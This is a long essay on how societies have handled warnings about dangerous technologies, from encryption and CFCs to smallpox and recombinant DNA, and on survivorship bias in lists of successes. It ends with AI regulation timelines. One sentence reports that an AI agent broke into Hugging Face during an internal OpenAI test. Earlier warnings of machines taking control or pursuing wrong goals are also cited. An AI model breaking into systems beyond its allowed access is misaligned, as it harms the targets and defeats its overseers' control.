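He uses encryption as a warning. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for businesses. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared it would lose the ability to read them. It tried to stop government funding of the research and then to restrict publication under arms-export rules. After a public outcry, the NSA began talking to academics in 1979, and for a while the two sides agreed on a limited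 security review.

That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption. Export controls cost American software companies sales, but people determined to get strong encryption still got it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded in 1996 that the benefits of wider use outweighed the harms, and most of the controls were gone within a few years. Manufacturers had built versions with deliberately weak encryption for export, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice.

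Vermeer gives two main reasons for the failure. Officials lost the agreement of the people they were regulating, and they tried to control knowledge and software, which anyone could copy. By contrast, all four successes in the table involved physical things that somebody could inspect or count, which probably explains much of the verification row.

The internet needed less control because it did not at first seem to threaten anyone's safety. The American government paid for much of the early work and then handed it to private organisations. One of these later refused a government request to make lawful surveillance easier by changing its technical standards.

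Scientists have twice called for a pause in some kinds of genetic engineering, with different results. The researchers who paused work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s were a small group worried mainly about laboratory safety, and they kept to the pause. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared, scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos that would become children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited such embryos anyway. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. By 2018 the field was larger and had more money in it than in the 1970s, and its members disagreed about ethics as well as safety.

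Vermeer concludes that controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI if dangerous systems need large resources and equipment that governments can track. If people could build such systems on ordinary computers, he thinks strict controls might fail as they did with encryption.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Even where governments cooperate, people have to run the aircraft, reactors and warning systems safely every day. Sociologists disagree about how far good organisation can achieve this.

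Charles Perrow, whose theory Sagan applied to nuclear false alarms, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in ways operators can't foresee or easily understand, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called the second property tight coupling.

His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. Another reading suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

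Perrow doubted that better management could solve this problem. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but they have to carry out set procedures immediately when it is tightly coupled. He thought no organisation could fully meet both demands.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage it, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. On the carriers, officers gave orders through the usual ranks in quiet periods, but during intense flight operations decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In one often-told story, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck. Aircraft in the air were sent to land bases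 while the crew searched for it, and the next day his superiors formally commended him.

The Berkeley group had picked organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had failed. Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces, whose record also looked excellent, and found many more dangerous incidents than he had expected. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had only described how some organisations kept accidents rare, and had never promised an end to them. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it sets no date by which an accident must happen. Its supporters can always say that a system with a good record has been lucky so far.

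Perrow and the Berkeley researchers were partly answering different questions. Perrow claimed that some accidents will always happen, while the Berkeley researchers studied how rare they can become. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and airlines have since greatly reduced the risk to passengers. This supports the Berkeley group's view of how much organisation can achieve, and it is consistent with Perrow's claim because crashes still happen.

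The dispute matters most for technologies where even one failure would be too many. A very low accident rate is good enough for airliners. Perrow himself thought society should accept aviation and keep improving it, but he wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because a single accident could be so terrible.

### What four cases can't show

A condition is necessary if no effort succeeds without it, and sufficient if every effort that has it succeeds. One success without a condition proves that it isn't necessary. For example, smallpox was eradicated without "few decisive actors", so that condition isn't necessary. Proving that a condition is necessary takes far more evidence, because even if all four successes had it, a fifth might not.

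Suppose that half of all successful efforts had a lasting institution. If we picked four successes at random, the chance that all four had one would be

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16.

That may sound small, but the table tests eight conditions. If each were present in half of all successes, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would turn up in all four cases is

1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 40%.

So we would often find a common factor by accident. The four cases are also famous ones, not a random sample, and people tend to remember efforts that left behind a treaty or an agency.

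Four successes can't show that a condition is sufficient, because that requires looking for failures that also met it. The malaria campaign had WHO's backing and cheap insecticide, and the Kyoto Protocol had broad scientific agreement and a permanent secretariat, yet both failed. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna imposed trade restrictions, as the ozone treaty threatened to do. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett reports that the restrictions had limited effect because the commission had only about 35 members and boats could sell their catch elsewhere.

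Conditions may also work only in combination. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. The table also leaves out some of what mattered. The task force's preface suggests that smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a pause in Sudan's civil war, which WHO could not bring about.

The answers also depend on when somebody fills in the table. At the start of 1985, the ozone column would have shown disputed science, no substitutes for many uses of CFCs, and deadlocked talks. Anyone forecasting from these eight conditions would probably have expected failure.

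## Do lists of successes misrepresent the record?

Aviation, the ozone layer, smallpox and nuclear weapons are familiar examples partly because all four have turned out well so far. A writer who treats them as typical risks survivorship bias.

### Wald's missing aircraft

Around 1943, the mathematician Abraham Wald was in a group of statisticians at Columbia University that advised the American military. In the popular story, officers planned to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, but Wald told them to armour the engines, which had few holes, because bombers hit there had not come back.

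Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that there is little evidence for the dramatic details of the Wald story. Wald's surviving memoranda are mathematical and contain no advice to the military on where to put armour. But W. Allen Wallis, who ran Wald's group, later confirmed the main point, that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most holes and that Wald had found a way to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

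Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, gives an example in which 400 aircraft fly a mission and 380 return:

| Hits | Aircraft that returned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 |

The aircraft that returned had taken 102 hits and survived them all, so on their own they would suggest that hits were harmless. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down the 20 missing aircraft and that every hit was equally dangerous. Let *q* be the chance of surviving one hit. If 32 aircraft came back with one hit, then about 32/*q* would have come back with one hit had the bullets been dummies. The same reasoning applies to the other rows, and the total has to equal the 80 aircraft that did not return untouched:

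32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80.

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing an aircraft down. Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

Wald could do this only because he knew how many aircraft had set out. To find the vulnerable parts, he also needed to know where hits normally land, and he suggested firing dummy bullets to find out. Without that information, if every hole on the returning aircraft were in the wings, he couldn't tell whether the enemy had hit only the wings or whether every hit elsewhere had brought the aircraft down. Similarly, anyone who wants a success rate from history needs to know how many dangers there were and how some of them came to be on the list.

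### Two invented histories

Suppose history contained twenty serious dangers from technology. A writer who wanted to reassure the public could easily find four successes to write about, whether people had managed sixteen of those dangers or only five. Readers couldn't tell from the list which was the case.

It would be different if the writers had drawn their four cases at random. The chance of drawing four successes would be

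(16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 38%

in the world with sixteen successes, and

(5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.1%

in the world with five. Four successes drawn at random would therefore be very strong evidence, 364 times as likely in the better world. Four successes picked for being successes are no evidence at all about the rate.

Real writers are probably somewhere in between, since they don't ignore failures completely. Suppose that a success is ten times as likely to come to mind as a failure. The chance that an example is a success is then 160/164, or 98%, in the better world and 50/65, or 77%, in the worse one. A success therefore favours the better world by about 1.3 to 1, compared with 3.2 to 1 if the example were chosen at random.

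A list of six successes still shows that there were at least six. But nobody knows how many dangers there have been in total, which is the figure that corresponds to Wald's 400 aircraft.

### The argument from past false alarms

Some optimists cite false alarms rather than dangers that people managed. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the investor Marc Andreessen traced the fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus stealing fire. In a public debate that year, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once thought passengers couldn't breathe on a train travelling at 50 km/h.

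In *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, posted on the EA Forum in 2023, a user called stepanlos sets out the reasoning behind such examples:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

The objection is that fire, writing, printing and trains make good examples because they all proved acceptably safe. Such lists leave out the people who warned against airships, because those people were right. The same goes for some pesticides and for food additives that turned out to cause cancer. The examples therefore support only a weaker first step, that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. Applying that to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

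A commenter replied that these technologies didn't start out safe. There are many more wrong ways to build an engine than right ones, and vehicles of every kind caught fire until engineers learned to prevent it. The commenter argued that people could do the same with AI if they can correct their mistakes and clean up afterwards, so anyone who predicts disaster would have to show that an AI system could gain such an advantage that nobody could react in time. The author answered that this still groups AI with technologies that people were able to improve, and that someone could just as easily group it with airships and conclude that it can't be made safe.

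The commenter is right that the safety of engines needs explaining, but the explanation is a different argument from LeCun's. That argument depends on whether AI developers can learn from failures as engine builders did, which a list of mistaken warnings can't show.

Some of the mocked warnings were also partly correct. The Substack writer algon33 points out that machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people value memorisation less, and coffee houses did become places where revolutionaries met. Some of the examples are doubtful, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The people who gave these warnings were wrong about the overall result, because the benefits were larger than they expected. Whether a warning counts as false therefore depends on whether we judge its specific prediction or its overall pessimism.

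Even a good record for new technology would not settle what to do about AI. Someone can believe nine in ten feared technologies turn out well and still think a one in ten chance of catastrophe is far too high.

### Checking the alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, reviews 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government regulated a risk that wasn't real. It counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist. This definition comes from *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007).

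Four of the 88 qualified: the American swine flu programme of 1976, the restrictions on saccharin and on food irradiation, and the response to Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In about a third of the cases the danger was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In another third the evidence was still unclear. The rest included warnings that never led to regulation.

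This result counts against the view that governments constantly regulate imaginary dangers. It bears less on LeCun's claim, because the definition leaves out false warnings that regulators ignored. The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, but it isn't one of the four. The 88 cases also came from people who were looking for overreaction, so four in 88 is the share of their accusations that proved correct, not the share of all warnings that were false.

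### Lists of disasters

Pessimists can make the same mistake by listing only failures. Even the invented world with sixteen successes has four failures, which is enough for such a list.

The best-known real list of this kind is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. It describes fourteen hazards for which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action in time. According to Hansen and Tickner, the editors also invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. But the agency chose its cases, partly to interest readers on both sides of the Atlantic, so the report can't show how often warnings go unheeded.

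The European Environment Agency's flyer for the report lists the hole in the ozone layer, but the response to it is also one of the most admired successes. Governments reached an effective agreement on CFCs, but it came 13 years after chemists first warned about them. Writers can therefore cite the case as evidence that treaties work or that governments act late.

Asbestos is another case that rarely appears on lists of successes. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust had injured people in workrooms where it hung in the air. *The Precautionary Principle in the 20th Century* (2013), a book edition of the agency's report, notes that the British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, and that the European Union followed.

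The other is leaded petrol. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead from exhausts would collect as dust on busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had found the additive and later invented CFCs, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that the company had no experimental data. At a government hearing in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed the harm. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the European phase-out lasted until 2005.

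Leaded petrol is therefore hard to classify. In 1970 it was plainly a failure of risk management. By 2012 almost every country had stopped using it, so someone who looks only at the final result could call the case a success, although several generations of children had breathed the lead by then.

### The year-2000 bug

When prevention works, there is little to see, so people may mistake a success for a false alarm. The year-2000 bug is the standard example. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Some people predicted that power grids and banks would fail.

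Programmers spent years correcting the software, at a cost usually estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. A centre set up with United Nations support shared advice between countries. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado over the new year so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack. When the date arrived, very little went wrong.

People still disagree about whether the repairs were needed. Critics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, noted that countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less and had hardly any more trouble. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from corrected programs that suppliers sold everywhere. They can also point to faults that got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received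 wrong results from Down's syndrome tests.

The quiet new year is almost no evidence for either side of this dispute. Suppose the danger was real and the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing a disaster. A quiet new year was then 95% likely, and it would have been certain if there was no danger. The comparison with countries that did less is better evidence, because it shows what happened with fewer repairs. It suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary and the worst predictions were exaggerated. But the Sheffield error shows that the fault was real, and large banks and governments with decades of old software probably had to fix it.

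Scientists could simulate what would have happened to the ozone layer without the treaty. Nobody has a comparable model of what would have happened to computers in 2000 without the Y2K repairs, and most prevented dangers get no such study. Many successes may be missing from every list because nothing happened that anyone would write about. The lists also leave out failures that nobody wanted to cite, so correcting for survivorship bias would not necessarily make the record look worse.

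### What one success can show

A bomber that returns with a hole in its wing proves that a bomber can fly home with that damage, though it doesn't show how many others were lost. Historical successes can likewise prove that something is possible. If someone claims that rival powers can never cooperate against a shared danger, the eradication of smallpox refutes the claim, however many other efforts failed.

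Whether a past success refutes a claim depends on exactly what was claimed. The eradication of smallpox doesn't refute the claim that rivals can't cooperate on a technology that gives each an advantage over the other. The control of nuclear weapons is better evidence against that claim, though it has been only a partial success. Neither case shows that people can control a system more intelligent than themselves, since no past case involved one.

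Studying how a success happened can also be useful when the success rate is unknown. Health workers could copy Foege's method of containing smallpox outbreaks without knowing how often disease campaigns succeed. But they had to test it outside Nigeria, because they couldn't tell from one success which of its features mattered.

### A fair test

To estimate how often people successfully manage dangerous technologies, researchers would have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go, before looking at the outcomes. For example, they could take every technology that a national science academy had warned about between 1950 and 1990. They would then include each technology because of the warning, whether it became a famous disaster, a famous success or neither.

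The success rate can change a great deal with the class of technologies chosen. In the invented world, people managed sixteen of twenty dangers. If five of the twenty involved competition between rival states, and people managed only two of those five, the success rate is 80% for all technologies but 40% for those that rivals competed over. The narrow class is closer to AI, but five cases are too few for a reliable rate. Using the broad class adds cases, but they include technologies as different as bicycles and nerve gas. Since no rule determines how broad the class should be, it is best to choose several classes in advance and report the rate for each.

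The severity of the feared harm matters for the same reason. Some Victorian doctors feared that the shaking of trains drove passengers mad, but there is no sign that experts of the time expected railways to wipe out humanity. Some leading AI researchers take that possibility seriously for AI. The class would be very small if it included only warnings of extinction that many specialists in the field shared.

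Starting from the original warnings would also avoid a subtler selection bias. In an EA Forum post, bgarfinkel observes that people who study threats to human survival worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. They may be right, but it means that a list of present fears is not a fair sample of past ones. Dangers that were easy to study may have dropped off the list because somebody solved them or showed that they were harmless.

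The researchers would next need rules for judging outcomes, including partial successes. They could ask how much harm had occurred thirty years after the warning. Leaded petrol would then not count as a success just because its use eventually ended. Different people should judge the outcomes and the conditions, because someone who knows that an effort succeeded is more likely to see strong institutions behind it.

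Finally, they would compare the conditions in successes with those in failures, such as leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee report that an equally effective alcohol additive was available in the 1920s. A few closely linked companies controlled production, and the harm was visible because at least ten of their workers had died of lead poisoning. In these three respects, the prospects for controlling leaded petrol looked at least as good as those for controlling CFCs in the 1980s. One clear difference is that independent scientists studied CFCs from the start, while almost nobody outside the industry studied leaded petrol for decades. A single pair of cases can't prove that independent science was decisive, but it is better evidence than another success with independent science would be.

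Some existing collections meet part of this standard. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur looked back at warnings from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology and judged which had been right, but he did not assess how society responded to them. Edward Miles and colleagues compared fourteen international arrangements in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), including several they judged ineffective. But their study covered only problems for which governments had already created an arrangement, so it omits cases where rivals never agreed on anything. There may be no dataset that starts from the warnings, follows every case to its outcome and records the conditions along the way. Without one, nobody can say whether people have managed most dangerous technologies or only a few.

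## How long did it take to get from warning to action?

Such a dataset would also show how quickly people act on warnings, and so how often they meet the timing condition, *A* + *E* < *L*. The four historical cases give a rough idea of *A* and *E*, but the figures depend heavily on which warning the count starts from.

### Choosing the first warning

For the ozone layer, the time from warning to action depends on which warning we count from. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper of June 1974 but only 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985. Firm evidence that chlorine was causing the hole came after the treaty. These dates are easy to get wrong. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that led to new policies, includes the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole, but governments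 signed it two months before scientists reported the hole.

The range is even wider for nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and the bombing of Hiroshima made the harm clear in 1945. The superpowers first limited their own missiles in 1972, 58 years after the novel and 27 years after Hiroshima.

Measuring from a shock shows how fast governments can move once they are alarmed. It is a poor guide for people facing a danger that is still mostly theoretical, because they can't know when a shock will come or whether it will leave them time to react. In the ozone case, action came 28 months after the shock but 13 years after the 1974 paper.

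### The intervals

In the table, a binding measure is one that governments or companies had to obey or pay for. It takes effect when the protection is in place or the danger stops growing.

| Danger and first warning | Warning to first binding measure | Measure to effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air collisions: Grand Canyon crash, 1956 | 26 months (Federal Aviation Act) | about 17 years (partly automated radar control) | about 19 years |
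| 737 MAX: first crash, 2018 | 4½ months (grounding) | immediate | 4½ months |
| Ozone: theory, 1974 | 13 years (Montreal Protocol) | about 13 years (chlorine and bromine over Antarctica peak) | about 26 years |
| Ozone: report of the hole, 1985 | 28 months (Montreal Protocol) | about 13 years | about 15 years |
| Smallpox: Jenner's vaccine, 1796 | 170 years (budget for eradication) | 11 years (last natural case) | 181 years |
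| Smallpox: Soviet proposal, 1958 | 8 years (budget for eradication) | 11 years | 19 years |
| Nuclear fallout: Bikini test, 1954 | 9 years (Partial Test Ban Treaty) | immediate, for the countries that signed | 9 years |
| Nuclear war: Hiroshima, 1945 | 27 years (SALT I) | 14 years (warhead total peaks) | 41 years |

Several of these dates are debatable. For smallpox, the table uses the 1966 budget rather than the 1959 resolution, which came with no special funds. Nobody needed a warning about smallpox, so counting from Jenner measures how long the world took to use a remedy. SALT I probably did little to cause the peak in warheads 14 years later. For the ozone layer, counting to its recovery, around 2040 over most of the world, would give 53 years from treaty to effect.

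A law that passes quickly can also take years to have its full effect. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The act required tankers to have double hulls, but shipowners had until 2015 to retire the last tankers without them.

### The fastest responses

After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, Europe's on 12 March and the American FAA on 13 March. That is about as fast as a government can act. The regulators already had the legal power to ground an aircraft without first proving the cause, and airlines could use other planes. But regulators had the same powers after the first crash, so the 135 days between that crash and the FAA's order are a better measure of how the system performed.

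Some treaties have also been quick. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late September governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, so diplomats had existing text to work from. The commitments were also small, since neither convention required anyone to close a reactor.

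The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis by a little over nine months, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and British had proposed a draft that allowed underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections. When the three governments met in Moscow in July 1963, they finished the treaty in less than two weeks. The crisis probably made the leaders more willing to sign, but they already had a draft to work from.

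An agency's order therefore seems to take at least a few days, and a treaty at least a few months. Governments moved that quickly only when somebody had already drafted the rules or set up an agency with the power to act.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists acted almost as quickly in 1974, although their research had not harmed anyone. The first warning came in the summer of 1971, after Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, that she planned to put genes from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in some animals, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her teacher there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz told him she would not continue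 the project. Berg later put the experiment on hold.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms, and scientists at the same conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy put Berg in charge. By the time his committee met in April 1974, other scientists were asking for materials to do the kind of experiment he had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

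The committee published its appeal in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics,
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

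They asked scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most such research in the United States, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

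That meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed to replace the pause, seven months after it began, with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. A few experiments remained off limits.

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 put this into practice. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes their four levels of laboratory protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. The guidelines also set three levels of safety for the bacteria. The middle level required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

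The voluntary pause came three years after Pollack's telephone call and 13 months after Boyer's talk. The first rules tied to research funding came almost two years later.

### Who obeyed, and why

Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, studied the episode in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). She reports that everyone observed the pause, even scientists who disagreed with it. Her main source is Berg, who had led the call for the pause. The claim is plausible because the field was small and its members knew one another, but a secret experiment would have been hard to detect.

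The letter's eleven signatories were among the world's best-known molecular biologists. They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own experiments had prompted the concern, so the signatories were giving up work they wanted to do. They kept the list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. Some scientists still resented the process. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon changed his mind, and he and Cohen voted against the recommendations at Asilomar.

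Fear of outside control helped too. On the last evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained that scientists and their institutions might have to pay damages if their research hurt someone. His talk frightened many attendees, and the group approved recommendations the next day. The scientists also hoped to keep politicians from writing a law. Congress considered several bills in the following years but passed none.

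After 1976 the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. Companies did not have to follow them, but David Baltimore, another of the organisers, says they always did. Grace suggests that public pressure gave companies a strong reason to comply, and that they had more money for safety than universities. But Yi notes that a university team in San Francisco broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Commercial interest in the field began even before Asilomar, since Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause.

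The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while proposing secret weapons work that used the same techniques. So "everyone" can only mean scientists who worked in the open.

The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so the case shows how fast scientists can stop work but not how well they would have protected the public. In an example from Grace, dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and new precautions halve the rate. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month.

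### Collingridge's dilemma

The biologists could stop easily in 1974 because few laboratories used the technique and no industry depended on it. For the same reason, they had little evidence about whether it was dangerous. The scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

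CFCs fit this description well. In the 1930s their makers could have chosen other chemicals at little cost, but nobody knew CFCs were dangerous until whole industries relied on them.

Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, so that mistakes would be easier to correct. The early bans on CFC sprays support his advice about keeping options open, since cheap alternatives to the sprays already existed.

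The dilemma is not equally severe for every technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that a new way of causing harm predicts delay better than a new technology does. Its example is a new engine, which still burns fuel and emits pollutants that regulators already understand. CFCs were an old product by 1974, but the way they destroyed ozone was a new discovery, so scientists needed time to test it and companies could dispute it. Knowing the mechanism doesn't always prevent delay, though. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and the article blames the continuing controversy mainly on opponents of regulation.

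The article also finds that risks from research are easier to control than risks from products already on sale, because public agencies fund much of the research and a fairly small network of experts can discuss the danger. It cites recombinant DNA as an example but leaves open whether the scientists assessed the risk well or were lucky.

### Szilard's early warning

Leo Szilard seemed to have escaped the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because he understood the danger of nuclear weapons years before anyone could build them. Grace studied his efforts too. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings and says nobody has independently checked them.

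Szilard correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than any existing one. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first bomb. By 1936 he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts. But MIRI concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it.

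Szilard had more success when he asked other physicists not to publish. Several held back sensitive results until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's group published measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, which showed that a chain reaction might work. According to MIRI, the paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Joliot-Curie's refusal undid most of Szilard's effort, whereas all eleven signatories of the DNA letter agreed to stop and apparently everyone else followed them.

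Grace thinks Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat. That may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. He set up a committee on uranium, but the committee does not appear to be why the American project later sped up.

One of Grace's main questions was whether it helps to work on a danger fifteen years or more before it arrives. Asilomar is no evidence either way, because she found no sign that anyone there had prepared for such distant risks. Baltimore knew of nobody who had foreseen the new technique, and recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Szilard started early, but his foresight changed little. The test ban and the Chernobyl conventions are better evidence that preparation helps, but in both cases people were drafting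 rules only a few years before the crisis, for a technology that already existed.

### Was visible harm necessary?

The recombinant DNA pause shows that people can act before anyone has been hurt. The Montreal Protocol is a partial example, because governments knew of the ozone hole but bargained mainly over forecasts. The Cuban missile crisis killed very few people, although fallout from earlier nuclear tests had already turned up in milk and children's teeth.

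Visible harm isn't enough either, as the long wait for a worldwide smallpox campaign shows. AI Impacts notes that suspicions of a laboratory origin for Covid-19 led to some efforts to restrict dangerous virus research but no significant change in policy. The cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody, yet it contributed to European opposition to genetically modified crops, a largely unrelated technology. A shock can therefore speed up rules that don't address the danger it revealed.

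How much evidence of harm people need before they act seems to depend on what they would have to give up. The biologists gave up a few experiments for seven months because of a danger that was still hypothetical. A theory was enough to persuade Americans to give up most CFC sprays, but not CFCs altogether. Even after Hiroshima, the superpowers didn't give up nuclear weapons, because each feared what the other would do if it held back alone.

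## How much time does AI leave?

People have warned about AI for so long that the time from warning to action depends on which warning we count from, even more than it did for the ozone layer. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued more specifically in *Science* that because machines act much faster than people, it may be too late to stop a machine by the time somebody notices it is pursuing the wrong goal.

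Like Samuel Butler's novel, both warnings came too early to guide a useful rule. The open letters of 2023 are a more reasonable starting point. In March of that year, thousands of people called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then the systems existed, many specialists shared the concern, and lawmakers could see which companies they would have to regulate. The count could also reasonably start in 2016, when Amodei and other researchers published a paper on how machine-learning systems might pursue the wrong objective. That would add almost seven years.

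The latest plausible date for the warning is July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Some binding laws already applied by then, so counting from that date makes the time from warning to action negative.

### The laws so far

The European Union's AI Act was probably the first binding law aimed at severe risks from frontier AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and legislators wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer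 to withdraw a model from the European market.

Several American states have also set new requirements. Tam's summary, *United States*, gives the dates for California, New York and Illinois.

| Measure | Applies from | Time since the March 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 28 months |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | 33 months |
| EU enforcement powers | August 2026 | 40 months |
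| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 45 months |
| Illinois's yearly independent audits | 2028 | at least 57 months |

By this count Europe took 28 months, as long as governments took to go from the report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. But the protocol limited the dangerous chemicals themselves, while the AI laws mostly regulate how developers handle risk. California's law, for example, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a model. Europe can keep a model off its market, but it probably can't stop an American company from training it and using it internally.

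### Federal action

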